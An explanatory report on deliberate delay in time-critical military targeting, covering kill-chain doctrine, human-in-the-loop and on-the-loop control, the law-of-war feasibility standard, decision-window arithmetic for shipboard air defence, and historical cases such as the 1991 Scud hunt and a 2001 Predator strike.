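# Deliberate Delay and Speed of Engagement in Time-Critical Targeting

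## Time-critical targeting and the delays built into it

Time-critical targeting means attacking, or defending against, a target that a force must engage within a short window or not at all. It includes air and missile defence, defence against drones, and strikes on targets that move or hide, such as mobile rocket launchers. Armed forces have spent decades shortening the time between spotting such a target and hitting it. They also require checks and approvals, which add delay, so that somebody considers a lethal decision before it becomes irreversible. Forces have long had to decide how long those delays should last and where in the process they should occur, and this has become harder now that software can recommend targets faster than people can examine them.

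A warship's radar may pick up an unknown aircraft flying towards the ship. The aircraft could be a fighter about to release a missile, or an airliner off its usual route. The crew can call it on the radio, look for a transponder signal and compare its track with airline schedules, but the aircraft gets closer while they check, and after a certain point a defensive missile will arrive too late. The crew will kill a planeload of passengers if they fire on an airliner, and may die themselves if they wait too long to fire on a fighter.

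A strike cell, the small headquarters team that matches targets to aircraft and weapons, is watching drone video of a missile launcher parked beside a farmhouse. The launcher's crew has started to stow its equipment and will probably drive off within ten minutes. Nobody in the cell is in danger, so unlike the ship's crew, they can let the target go without risking their own lives. If they take too long, they lose this chance to strike. The launcher may then fire on someone tomorrow, or the drone may follow it and offer a cleaner shot on an empty road. If they hurry, they may learn afterwards that a family was in the farmhouse.

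### The kill chain

Both engagements follow the same six steps, which soldiers call the kill chain: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018), a manual of American targeting doctrine, describes them in detail. The Joint Chiefs have since replaced that edition, and web access to current joint publications requires a military access card (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025). The Joint Targeting School's *Joint Targeting Staff Course Syllabus* (2026) still lists the same six steps for dynamic and time-sensitive targets.

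In the find step, a sensor detects something that might be a target. Staff then pursue it at once, pass it to the planners, keep looking, or drop it, in some cases by entering it on the no-strike list of protected places and things. In the fix step, they turn more sensors on the possible target to establish what it is and exactly where it is. This step should produce positive identification, meaning reasonable certainty that it is a lawful military target, and an estimate of how long it will stay exposed. Then they track it. If they lose it behind a hill, they will probably have to fix it again, and perhaps find it again.

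Most of the deliberate delay in the chain occurs in the fourth step, which is also named "target". Staff confirm that the attack fits the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom troops may use force. They choose a weapon, clear the airspace and estimate the harm to nearby civilians. They also need a decision from the engagement authority, the person or rank with the power to approve that attack. The Joint Chiefs of Staff acknowledge that all this "can be time-consuming", and they allow staff to start on it while others are still fixing and tracking.

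In the engage step, the order goes to the weapon's crew, who must receive and understand it. Identity checks continue during the attack in case something changes. In the assess step, someone looks at the result, and a confirmed miss may justify a second attack.

An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete the chain on its own, with much shorter coordination and approval. A warship defending itself is in a similar position because its radar, captain and missiles are all on board. The whole chain may therefore take only a few minutes, and every check has to fit within that time.

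### Planned and dynamic targeting

Most of the targets an air force bombs in a large campaign are not time-critical. In deliberate, or planned, targeting, staff identify a target early enough to schedule an attack. The US Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* describes a planning process that usually takes 72 to 96 hours and ends in a daily order assigning aircraft to missions. Dynamic targeting covers targets that staff found too late for that order or left out of it. According to the US Army's *Army Targeting* (2023), developing a target may take weeks to months in a joint headquarters and minutes to hours in a tactical unit.

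The US Air Force holds that planned and dynamic targeting differ in the timing of the steps, not in their substance. The Joint Chiefs of Staff take nearly the same view. They apply the same general standards of diligence to both, but accept that staff may know less about a dynamic target before an attack. They treat the target as fully developed once the intelligence is sufficient for the operational and legal requirements. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether targeting with less information can meet the same standards.

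Someone also has to approve an attack on an unplanned target while the target is exposed, which takes several minutes. For a planned mission, senior commanders have already approved the attack and engagement authority normally passes to the aircrew, so approval adds no delay on the day.

Deliberate and dynamic targeting overlap more than their definitions suggest. Staff plan attacks on "on-call" targets in advance without setting a time, then usually carry them out by dynamic targeting. The Field Artillery Association's *Deliberate versus Dynamic Targeting* considers a target that planners had selected, but that an unexpected sensor found and an unassigned weapon struck. It concludes that this case could fit either category under the joint definition.

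American doctrine also has a narrower category, time-sensitive targets, which an older US Army manual, *Targeting*, called time-critical. A joint force commander singles out these few targets for immediate response because they are valuable and fleeting or because they threaten friendly forces. The US Army points out that hitting them quickly takes considerable planning beforehand. Commanders do much of that planning by setting rules of engagement and kill boxes, which are bounded volumes of ground and airspace where aircraft may attack without further coordination.

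### Deliberate friction and ordinary delay

Deliberate friction is a delay, check or approval that a force puts into the kill chain on purpose, so that someone considers the lethal decision. The Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz used "friction" differently, for the accidents and confusion that make simple things difficult in war. Deliberate friction takes four forms, which the launcher example can illustrate.

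| Kind of friction | What happens in the strike cell | The delay ends when | It fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information check | Analysts look for the farmhouse on the no-strike list and search earlier video for people | they have an answer | no answer comes in time, or they settle for a poor one |
| Approval by a higher rank | The cell sends the case to a general who holds engagement authority | the general decides | the general signs without reading |
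| A second person | Another analyst studies the same video and gives a separate opinion | both have reported | the second analyst defers to the first |
| Enforced waiting time | Nobody may fire until a set time after the recommendation | the clock runs out | people spend the time on something else |

Checks, approvals and second opinions take time because people are doing work. An enforced wait only adds time, in the hope that people will use it to think. When a rule sets a minimum interval between a recommendation to use lethal force and the engagement, this report calls that interval a minimum deliberation time. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list many checks and approvals for the target step, but no fixed wait.

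Much of the delay in the kill chain serves no purpose. A radio link drops, two headquarters use software that cannot exchange files, or the one officer who can approve the strike is asleep. One way to tell this kind of delay from deliberate delay is to ask whether the force would remove it if it could do so without any effort or expense. It would fix the radio immediately but hesitate to abolish the check against the no-strike list. An approval that a headquarters added after a bad strike years ago, and that officers now grant by habit, is harder to classify. It began as a deliberate delay and may have lost its purpose without anyone noticing.

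Deliberate and accidental delays both use up the time available to strike a target, so a force that wants to move faster can often cut the accidental ones without touching the checks that protect civilians. For time-sensitive targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommend several measures to reduce accidental delay, including communications systems that work together and clear guidance on what counts as such a target. They also recommend giving authority to the command post with the best information and a direct line to the weapon's crew. This can remove a layer of approval, and so shorten deliberate delay as well. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries* (Tollast, Sylvia and Savill, 2026) analyses the technology but also includes changes to organisation and procedure among its main recommendations, which suggests that European forces have similar work to do.

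### In the loop and on the loop

When software takes over part of the chain, people's remaining role is usually described by their place in the "loop". A human in the loop must approve each engagement, while a system with a human on the loop engages unless that person stops it. The strike cell has humans in the loop. A ship's last line of defence against incoming missiles may have to operate with a human on the loop, because a missile can arrive before anyone has time to approve a shot.

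An operator in the loop who cannot decide holds the weapon back, while an operator on the loop who cannot decide lets it fire. A minimum deliberation time therefore keeps an operator in the loop from approving too quickly, but on the loop it has to keep the machine from firing until someone has had a fair chance to object.

Neither arrangement guarantees that anyone will think about the decision. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, argues that simply placing a person in front of a machine gives a false sense of security. She worries mainly about automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. She also notes that human intervention can make matters worse, as when US Navy pilots must keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch because manual corrections make a crash more likely.

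*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that monitors civilian harm, uses a fictional story to show how the bias might work in a strike. Airwars bases the story on technology that it says advanced militaries already use. An analyst works with a decision-support system, software that gathers data and recommends targets or actions to a human who decides. The system has translated a man's text message as "launching soon" and given him a risk score of seven out of ten, enough to class him as an enemy fighter. The duty translator is unavailable. The analyst has three minutes to review the evidence, skips some of it and confirms the score, and the analyst's superiors quickly sign off. On paper, this chain has an information check, a higher approval and a person in the loop throughout. Because the story is fiction, it cannot show how often such things happen, but it does show how steps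 that add friction can stay in the process when there is no longer time to do them properly.

### What the law requires

The legal minimum comes from Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid, or at least minimise, harm to civilians. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions.

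What the law requires then depends on the meaning of "feasible". When they joined the treaty, Britain and several other states declared that they take it to mean practicable or practically possible in the humanitarian and military circumstances at the time. The time available is one of those circumstances. If the launcher's crew is asleep, the strike cell can look back through an hour of video and is legally expected to make a check of that kind. If the launcher's engine is already running, the same search may not be feasible.

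This is also why Article 57 sets no minimum delay before an attack. A two-minute minimum would forbid a ship to defend itself against a missile detected ninety seconds before impact. It would also excuse a strike cell that watched a farmhouse for only two minutes when it could have watched all afternoon. There are proposals for a fixed minimum, but their supporters have to defend it as a policy addition to the treaty.

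Attackers must follow some rules however little time they have. They may target only fighters and military objectives, and they may not cause excessive civilian harm. The ICRC, the Red Cross body that promotes the law of war, lists feasible precautions as a final requirement after these rules. Article 57 also requires constant care to spare civilians throughout military operations, which gives lawyers some ground to ask why there was so little time.

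The wording is slightly different for the ship. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of how international law applies to cyber operations, notes that a paragraph of Article 57 on operations at sea or in the air calls for "all reasonable" precautions instead of "all feasible" ones. Lawyers usually read this as a little less demanding, and the paragraph gives no number either.

Allies also disagree about what to do when time runs out and doubt remains. NATO's targeting doctrine, *AJP-3.9*, includes a presumption that an object normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, is not contributing to military action. The United States entered a reservation, arguing that a legal presumption might demand more certainty than combat allows. In 2023 the Pentagon moved closer to the NATO position by revising its law-of-war manual so that commanders presume people and objects to be protected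 unless the available information indicates otherwise. Under such a presumption, not having finished checking a target is a reason not to fire.

### The moral case on each side

The case for deliberate delay starts from the idea that a person should consider who is about to die and why before deciding to kill, and should be able to answer for the decision afterwards. There are two separate reasons for this. The first is that people who stop to think make fewer mistakes. The second is that the person targeted is owed a considered decision, even if thinking doesn't reduce mistakes. Someone who accepts only the first reason should give up the delay once a faster method proves more accurate, while someone who accepts the second still has a reason to keep it.

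There is also a moral case for speed, because delay can kill one's own people and those they protect. A captain has a duty to the sailors on board, and the strike cell may be the only defense a town has against the launcher. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell commanders to weigh the risk to civilians and friendly forces against the danger of not engaging. They expect the balance to depend on the stakes. In a major campaign, a commander may accept more risk to civilians to hit weapons of mass destruction quickly, whereas in a limited operation the risk of civilian harm may call for slower and more detailed coordination.

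Michael Santoro, a professor of management writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, accepts that killing calls for human judgement but doesn't think it should be left to the last few seconds. In his example, intelligence has linked a threat to a white van, and soldiers have just seen one. They could miss a real threat or attack harmless people, and no procedure removes both risks. Santoro thinks commanders and designers should decide beforehand how to balance these risks, because a tired operator under pressure will do so badly and inconsistently. He would keep operators as monitors who step in when the whole system is going wrong.

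Santoro's argument is strongest for the ship, where the last few seconds leave little time to think. It is weaker for the strike cell, which may have ten minutes and a clear picture. He assumes the operator knows no more than the system does, in which case a human veto adds little. But an analyst may notice something the rules don't cover, such as washing on a line behind the farmhouse. Santoro also offers no measurements of how well operators and pre-set rules perform, so his essay gives a reason to test last-minute approval, but not yet to drop it.

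Deaths caused by a hasty strike are also easier to identify than deaths caused by delay. Investigators can name the family killed in the farmhouse, but they can name the people killed by an escaped launcher only if someone traces a later attack back to it, and it may never have fired again.

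## Calculating the time available for a decision

How long a force can delay is partly a matter of arithmetic. The calculation is simplest in air defence, where the target flies towards the defender at a measurable speed. The result is the decision window, the time left for human judgement after subtracting the time needed for sensing, processing and the interceptor's flight.

### The formula

Suppose a ship's radar detects a missile flying straight at the ship. Five quantities settle how long the crew can think before launching an interceptor:

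- R0 is the range at which the sensors detect the target.
- Rk is the nearest range at which the crew can accept an interception.
- v is the target's speed.
- u is the interceptor's average speed.
- s is the time the ship's systems need to track the target, work out where to aim and ready the launcher.

The target takes (R0 − Rk)/v seconds to fly from the point of detection to the last acceptable point. The interceptor needs Rk/u seconds to reach that same point, so it has to leave that much earlier. Processing takes another s seconds. The decision window D is what remains:

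D = (R0 − Rk)/v − Rk/u − s

Collecting the terms gives a more compact form:

D = [R0 − Rk(1 + v/u)]/v − s

If D is negative, the interceptor will arrive too late even if nobody stops to think at all.

R0 is often much shorter than a radar's maximum range because the curve of the earth hides low-flying missiles. *A study of the measures of effectiveness for the JMSDF Aegis destroyer* (Ito, 1995) gives the distance to the radar horizon in nautical miles as 1.23 × (√radar height + √target height), with both heights in feet. For a radar 55 feet up, a missile four metres above the waves comes over the horizon at about 25 km. Ito thinks even this is optimistic, since the radar may not detect a small missile as soon as it appears. A radar's maximum range varies with the fourth root of the target's radar cross-section, a measure of how strongly the target reflects radar. If a missile reflects a tenth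 as much, the radar can detect it only within 56% of the original range.

Rk is greater than zero because interceptors need some distance to work and because the wreckage of a fast missile keeps coming after the missile is hit. Ito cites a rule of thumb that the danger zone from wreckage extends about one kilometre for each multiple of the speed of sound, or about two kilometres for a missile at Mach 2. Rk may be far larger against an aircraft carrying missiles, because the defending crew wants to stop the aircraft before it is close enough to release them. An article on the naval affairs forum CIMSEC describes this as protecting one safety zone against the aircraft and a smaller one against the missile.

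Published figures for "reaction time" are risky to use as s. Ito's figure, for example, includes the time for getting the crew to their stations, checking whether the target is friendly and the commander's final decision. If an analyst uses such a figure as s and then checks whether the remaining window is long enough for a commander to decide, the decision time is counted twice.

The formula also assumes constant speeds and a straight path. A vertically launched interceptor climbs before it turns towards the target, which adds time at short range.

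### Three cases

In the following examples, the systems take 10 seconds and the interceptor averages 900 metres per second. The last column shows the time available to decide on the first shot if the crew wants to keep enough time for a second.

| Target | Detected at | Nearest interception | Speed | Decision window | Left after a five-second pause | Window if a second shot must remain possible |
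|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsonic sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 5 km | 300 m/s | 51 s | 46 s | 37 s |
| Supersonic sea-skimming missile | 25 km | 5 km | 900 m/s | 7 s | 2 s | none |
| One slow attack drone | 10 km | 2 km | 50 m/s | 148 s | 143 s | 140 s |
| Twenty such drones, one at a time | 10 km | 2 km | 50 m/s | 7 s each | 2 s each | 7 s each |

The subsonic missile takes about 67 seconds to fly from 25 km to 5 km. The interceptor's flight takes about 6 of those seconds and processing takes 10, which leaves about 51 for the decision. Tripling the missile's speed cuts the decision time by much more than two-thirds, because the 16 seconds for interceptor flight and processing stay the same.

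Ito's own estimates show a similar fall in available time as missile speed rises. He assumes a Mach 2 interceptor that meets the missile five nautical miles (9 km) from the ship. The crew then has about 60 seconds to launch against a Mach 0.9 missile flying at 40 feet, under 20 seconds against a Mach 2 missile and 5 seconds against a Mach 3.5 missile. These figures include processing time, so if processing took 10 seconds, the crew couldn't launch in time against the Mach 3.5 missile.

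Crews report times in the same range. A US Navy training text, *Ship Self-Defense System (SSDS)*, puts the time from detecting an anti-ship cruise missile to engaging it at under a minute. The destroyer USS Carney defended shipping in the Red Sea against Houthi attacks, some with ballistic missiles, in 2023 and 2024. In *USS Carney had ‘seconds’ to respond to anti-ship ballistic missiles* (Nieberg, 2024), its captain said that engaging a ballistic missile took "anywhere from nine to 20 seconds" from start to finish. In that time the crew had to judge whether the missile was inbound and within reach, and make sure nobody was out on deck.

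A five-second pause uses little of the time available against the subsonic missile. Against the supersonic missile, it leaves only two seconds to spare. If the radar detects that missile 1.5 km later than expected, those two seconds are lost and the pause makes the shot too late. The crew can think during the pause, so it adds no delay if they would have spent five seconds thinking anyway.

For the drones, the total time spent pausing depends on whether the crew decides on each contact separately or on the whole group at once. Twenty separate pauses take 100 of the 148 seconds. A single pause before deciding to engage the whole group takes only five, but the crew then applies one judgement to all twenty contacts, including any they have misidentified.

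Before firing a second shot, the crew must see whether the first one worked. Doing this and launching again takes a time a, assumed here to be five seconds. The first interception must then happen at a range of at least Rk(1 + v/u) + va, and substituting this range for Rk in the formula gives the window for the first shot. Allowing for a second shot shortens that window by 14 seconds against the subsonic missile. Against the supersonic one, there would be no time for a second shot even if the crew could judge the first instantly.

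Crews can instead save time by firing two interceptors together. In Ito's model, one interceptor has a 70% chance of a kill, and two have a 91% chance if their failures are independent. But firing two uses more of the ship's limited supply of missiles. The Carney's captain told Nieberg that his crew used the ship's gun against some targets to stay in the fight longer.

### What people can decide in different systems

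Some defences must fire too quickly for anyone to decide on each shot. A rocket-propelled grenade fired from 100 metres away and flying at 250 metres per second hits an armoured vehicle after 0.4 seconds. Active protection systems such as Trophy and Iron Fist destroy these weapons within milliseconds, according to *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Guns that shoot down incoming rockets and mortar shells have a few seconds. The group wants a five-second minimum for most lethal decisions but would exempt both kinds of system. Crews can still decide when to switch these systems on.

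Aegis, the US Navy's main air-defence system for ships, and Patriot, the US Army's ground-based system, face a wider range of targets. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares their operating modes.

| What the system does | Aegis mode | Patriot mode | The crew's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks out threats for the crew to engage | Auto SM | Semi-automatic | Must order each engagement |
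| Fires at targets that meet preset conditions | Auto-Special | Automatic | Can halt an engagement |

The first row has a human in the loop, and the second has a human on the loop. Switching from the first to the second moves most of the human judgement to an earlier time. Whitely (2001) explains in *An Introduction to SSDS Concepts and Development* that operators of a related ship system enter the conditions for semi-automatic and automatic engagement beforehand and then monitor what the system does. By the time a missile appears, they have already decided what sort of target the ship will fire at, and they can only interrupt the system.

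How long the crew has to interrupt an engagement depends on when the system fires. Suppose an automatic system engages the subsonic missile from the table as soon as processing ends. The crew has almost no time to object before launch, but if they can abort the interceptor in flight, as Patriot operators can, they have the roughly 18 seconds of its flight to do so. A designer could instead make the system wait until the last useful moment, which would give the crew the full 51 seconds but leave no time for a second shot. A human can halt the engagement in both designs, so anyone judging such a system should ask how many seconds the crew has.

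Automatic fire also needs conditions that the system can recognise reliably. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) draws on Hawley's more than 35 years of work with Patriot as an engineering psychologist. A contractor's engineer told him that Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where the sky is more crowded and misidentification is more likely, and its automatic mode gives operators few chances to influence an engagement. Hawley still thinks automation is necessary against large numbers of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm people approving each shot. But he argues that the Army used the automatic mode without enough training or caution, and that this contributed to Patriot's shootdowns of friendly aircraft in 2003.

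The two services have used these similar modes differently. According to CSET, Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, while the Navy had several sailors work on identifying each aircraft even when Aegis was in an autonomous mode. Hawley wrote in a later letter, *Controlling armed robots*, that the Army was slowly backing away from fully automatic use.

When sensors detect targets at long range, a crew may have several minutes to respond to an aircraft, a slow drone or a subsonic missile, which is enough time to approve each engagement and consult someone else. But a ballistic missile launched from hundreds of kilometres away may still arrive too soon for a person to handle each step.

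Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College Press, argues that American policy should stop fixating on what an operator can do after activating an autonomous weapon and instead define appropriate human judgement across the whole engagement. This makes sense when the window is half a second, because the earlier decisions are the only human ones. When the window is 51 seconds, what the operator can do after activation still matters a great deal, and a policy that covered only the earlier decisions would waste that time.

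### Buying time

The most effective way to lengthen the window is usually to detect the target earlier. Ito modelled a destroyer protecting the sea within ten nautical miles (19 km) of itself. Cutting its reaction time from ten seconds to five or three moved the first interception outwards only slightly, and faster interceptors helped somewhat more. Detecting missiles at 40 nautical miles (74 km), well beyond the ship's own horizon, let the destroyer protect the whole area even against a Mach 3.5 missile. Ito used a simplified model with assumed values, but earlier detection is also the most effective change when the formula is applied to the cases above.

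He was measuring the area the ship could defend, though. Faster processing adds more decision time than a faster interceptor does. Cutting processing from 10 seconds to 5 would lengthen the supersonic window from 7 seconds to 12, while doubling the interceptor's speed would add less than 3 seconds. A force that speeds up its processing can give the crew the extra time to decide or use it to fire sooner.

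A ship needs a sensor elsewhere to see beyond the horizon. Ito describes the Royal Navy's Sea King radar helicopter, which could reportedly detect a sea-skimming missile at 45 nautical miles (83 km). Detection at that range would lengthen the subsonic window from 51 seconds to about four minutes and the supersonic window from 7 seconds to just over a minute. The Royal Navy rejected a radar helicopter before the Falklands War but ordered one after the war began. Ships can also share radar data, as American ships do through the Cooperative Engagement Capability network. These arrangements depend on working data links and on having an aircraft in the air at the right time. The crew may also have to use part of the extra time waiting for better information to identify a distant radar contact.

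Layered defence gives the crew more time to decide by reducing Rk. If a ship has a dependable short-range weapon to back up its main missiles, the crew can let a target come closer before they commit. Moving the nearest acceptable interception from 5 km to 2 km would raise the subsonic window to 64 seconds and the supersonic one to 13. But if that interception fails, a missile at 900 metres per second hits about two seconds later. The extra time also depends on the inner layer working, and Ito cites reports that the French and British navies had come to doubt close-in guns against modern missiles.

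Layers can also have different rules. Whitely describes a fictional battle in which officers first evaluate the attackers, then engage them in semi-automatic mode, and use full automatic only for the last kills. This way, people make the decisions while they have time to.

A crew can also start with a reversible response. According to the Navy manual's text on the *Phalanx Close-in Weapon System (CIWS)*, a ship's self-defence system can jam a missile or launch decoys as well as fire. Nulka, a decoy that Ito describes, hovers for up to two minutes to lure a missile away. If the contact turns out to be an airliner, the ship has wasted a decoy but killed nobody. A force could therefore automate the decoys and still require a person's approval to fire missiles. Decoys give the ship another chance if the crew deliberates for too long, though they don't add seconds to D. An enemy can detect jamming,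 however, and some missiles home in on it.

### Signs of a misjudged window

Interceptions closer to the ship than planned are one warning sign. In January 2024 a Houthi cruise missile came within a mile of the destroyer USS Gravely before the ship's Phalanx gun shot it down. CNN's *US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea* reported that American destroyers in the area had stopped earlier missiles at eight miles or more. The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer* said it was unclear how this one got through. The crew may have detected it late, or earlier shots may have missed, so the incident doesn't prove that anyone took too long to decide. After such an event, a navy should check its assumed detection range and processing time against the ship's records.

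Detection range also varies from day to day. When Ito included this variation in a simulation, the range of the first interception varied widely too. A minimum deliberation time that fits the average window will therefore sometimes exceed the time available.

The window may also start later than the formula assumes. Whitely describes restrictive rules of engagement as "collapsing the battlespace". If a crew may not fire at an aircraft until it does something hostile, the range at that moment matters more than the range at detection. Crews may also be slower in peacetime. An Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with Exocet missiles in 1987, when the United States was not at war with Iraq, and Whitely concludes that a ship may need to respond instantly even in peacetime. A value of s measured with everyone at battle stations is too low for a crew on routine watch.

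Some required approvals cannot arrive in time. After the second friendly shootdown in 2003, the Air Force required its own controllers to authorise every Patriot engagement. Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for this, so the rule in effect took Patriot out of the fight. Crews may also improvise delays when official procedure gives them none. Patriot units tried to get a second look by keeping launchers on standby while the system stayed in automatic mode. The second shootdown followed when an officer ordered the launchers to ready without intending to fire.

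The crew's behaviour can reveal an error in either direction. Hawley quotes a general's description of the job as almost 24 hours of boredom "followed by one minute of panic". An operator who spends that minute working out what is going on has little time left to decide. Operators who approve everything may trust the system too much or may have too little time to question it. If they approve within two seconds when the formula gives them 50 seconds, lack of time isn't the reason, and the force can require more checking without losing the chance to fire.

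## What delay costs against mobile and fleeting targets

Air defenders can work out their deadline because the target is flying towards them, but a strike cell watching a parked launcher usually can't. The launcher may leave in one minute or in forty, so the cell can only estimate the chance of losing it while somebody checks.

### The chance of losing the target

A simple model needs one number, the mean time m that targets of this kind stay in place. It assumes that a target is equally likely to leave in any given minute, however long it has already been there. If the cell delays for a time d, the chance that the target leaves in the meantime is

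1 − exp(−d/m)

For short delays, this is almost the same as d/m. The table compares two targets of this kind with a third that the cell knows in advance will stay for exactly 30 minutes. A weapon needs 10 minutes to reach the third target.

| Delay | Chance of loss, mean stay 10 minutes | Chance of loss, mean stay 60 minutes | Chance of loss, known stay of 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds | 0.8% | 0.1% | 0% |
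| 1 minute | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| 5 minutes | 39% | 8% | 0% |
| 30 minutes | 95% | 39% | 100% |

If targets stay for ten minutes on average, the five-second minimum that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants would lose fewer than one in a hundred of them, and a five-minute wait for a general's approval would lose about four in ten. When the cell knows how long the target will stay, it can delay for up to 20 minutes before losing the target. Fixed targets such as buildings and bridges are the extreme case because they can't leave during a delay. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *From Sensor to Shooter* reports that approval of fixed targets in the 1999 Kosovo campaign took 14 days on average, with more than a dozen nations voting on what to bomb. That delay may have held up the campaign.

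The model underestimates the risk of losing a target by waiting when the target is getting ready to leave. The launcher crew beside the farmhouse has begun to stow its equipment, so the chance that it will drive off in the next minute keeps rising.

A force can estimate m from its own records by dividing the total minutes it spent watching such targets by the number it saw leave. If it watched a dozen launchers for 200 minutes in total and eight drove off, m is 25 minutes. Averaging only the stays of those eight would ignore the time the other four remained in place, and would usually overstate the losses from delay.

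Approval is only part of the delay. If sensing and flight take s minutes, approval takes another a minutes, and targets stay m minutes on average, the chance that the target is still there when the weapon arrives is exp(−s/m) × exp(−a/m). With a mean stay of ten minutes and an aircraft two minutes away, a five-minute approval cuts the chance from 82% to 50%. If the aircraft is 30 minutes away, the same approval cuts it from 5% to 3%. In that case, the force would gain little by abolishing approval and a great deal by moving the aircraft closer. Staff can also seek approval while the aircraft is on its way, and approval then adds delay only if it takes longer than the flight.

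The expected harm from a delay is the chance of losing the target multiplied by the harm it would do if it escaped. Suppose an escaped launcher kills four people on average. If launchers stay in place for a mean of ten minutes, a five-minute delay adds about 1.6 expected deaths. That falls to about 0.8 if the force can expect to find and destroy half of the escaped launchers before they fire.

The harm an escaped target can do varies widely. The Iranian launchers that American forces struck in August 2026 held rockets that lay sea mines. Altman, Trevithick and Rogoway (2026) warned in The War Zone that such rockets put a critical shipping route at great risk, so a single escaped launcher might do harm far beyond one explosion. One escape matters much less when the enemy has many similar targets. Rosenau (2001), in the RAND study *Special Operations Forces and Elusive Enemy Ground Targets*,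 cites an estimate that North Vietnam needed only 15 trucks a day to supply its forces in the South. American aircraft were flying up to 450 sorties a day against the supply route, but Rosenau thinks it almost certain that 15 trucks would still get through. Approving an attack on any one truck faster would therefore have made little difference to the war.

### The hunt for Iraqi Scuds in 1991

In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired 88 modified Scud missiles at Israel, Saudi Arabia and Bahrain, and the American-led coalition spent much of the war looking for the launchers. The missiles were inaccurate, and General Norman Schwarzkopf, the American commander, described them at the outset as "militarily insignificant", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Three*. But coalition leaders feared that Israel would retaliate and that its Arab enemies would then leave the coalition,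 so they couldn't ignore the launchers.

Iraqi missile crews were hard to catch before they fired. Soviet crews took as long as 90 minutes to set up and launch this type of missile, but Rosenau reports that the Iraqis had cut the time to under half an hour. When British special forces found a target, bombs took 50 minutes or more to arrive. If a team had spotted a launcher at the start of a 90-minute set-up, aircraft could have arrived up to 40 minutes before the launch. With a 30-minute set-up, they would have arrived at least 20 minutes after it.

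Communications and flight probably took up much of the 50 minutes, although no published figure separates them from approval time. A team's message went to the air headquarters in Riyadh, then to a radar aircraft, then to the strike aircraft. At first the teams had no agreed procedure for requesting a strike and had to use the emergency radio frequency. Some soldiers grew tired of waiting and bypassed the relay by firing their own shoulder-launched missiles at Iraqi vehicles.

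The coalition also kept aircraft circling over the launch areas, hoping to hit launchers just after they fired. At night the flash was visible from 30 miles away. Crews saw 42 launches but located the target well enough to release a weapon in only eight cases. (The official postwar survey describes the 42 sightings as launches. Rosenau, who cites it, describes them as launchers.) These aircraft were already nearby and had permission to look for launchers, so slow approval doesn't explain the other 34 cases. Their sensors could not reliably tell a launcher from a lorry or a decoy. According to the official survey, knowing that a missile had just come from a particular square mile was generally not enough for a crew to find the launcher.

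Delay mattered here because it enlarged the area to search. A launcher driving at 30 miles an hour could be five miles away ten minutes after firing, which meant a search area of about 79 square miles. The area grows with the square of the time. At the same speed, waiting five more minutes would increase it to about 177 square miles, while five more seconds would add only about one square mile. Launchers mostly kept near roads, so the real area was smaller, and one British sergeant said he could generally work out from the road layout where a launcher would go.

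The Scud hunt used many aircraft for very little confirmed destruction. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Scud War, Round Two* counts 2,493 sorties. The official survey counted about 1,460 strikes because it excluded support flights and patrols that ended up bombing other targets. Only about 215 of those strikes were on reported mobile launchers. Aircrews claimed to have destroyed around 80 launchers, but the survey could not confirm any of them, and United Nations inspectors later found that Iraq still had as many as 19.

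The hunt may still have slowed the Iraqis down. They fired 4.7 missiles a day in the first week and 1.5 a day afterwards, though the rate rose again near the end. Rosenau doubts that the ground teams caused much of the fall. After the first week, Iraq fired at Israel from the area the teams were searching at about the same rate as it fired at the Arab states from an area they were not searching. He does credit the teams with a strategic success, because their presence helped persuade Israel to stay out of the war.

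### The leaders who got away in 2001

Ten years later in Afghanistan, approval had become the main source of delay. Lambeth (2005), in *Air Power Against Terror*, a RAND history of the campaign's first months, says that data often passed from a sensor to a strike aircraft in under ten minutes, where it had once taken hours or days. In the first six weeks, the air operations centre in Saudi Arabia reportedly had senior Taliban or al-Qaeda figures in view as many as ten times but never received clearance soon enough to attack them.

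On the first night of bombing, 7 October 2001, a Predator drone armed with Hellfire missiles followed a convoy from a Taliban compound near Kandahar into the city. The convoy stopped outside a building that one observer took for a mosque and another for a house. Some observers thought they saw Mullah Omar, the Taliban leader, get out. The operations centre asked for permission to fire. General Tommy Franks, the commander in Florida, was reportedly inclined to agree, but his legal adviser warned that the convoy might be a trick to provoke civilian deaths. Franks also needed approval from Washington. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld gave it immediately, but by then the man had disappeared. The Predator fired at the people who remained, with no apparent strategic effect.

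The drone and its missile were already overhead, so nearly all the time between the request and the shot was spent on approval. But the operations centre made its request only after the convoy had stopped beside a mosque. A strike on the open road would probably have put fewer bystanders at risk, and that chance had passed before the approval process began. The identification was also uncertain, so faster approval might have led to the wrong person being killed.

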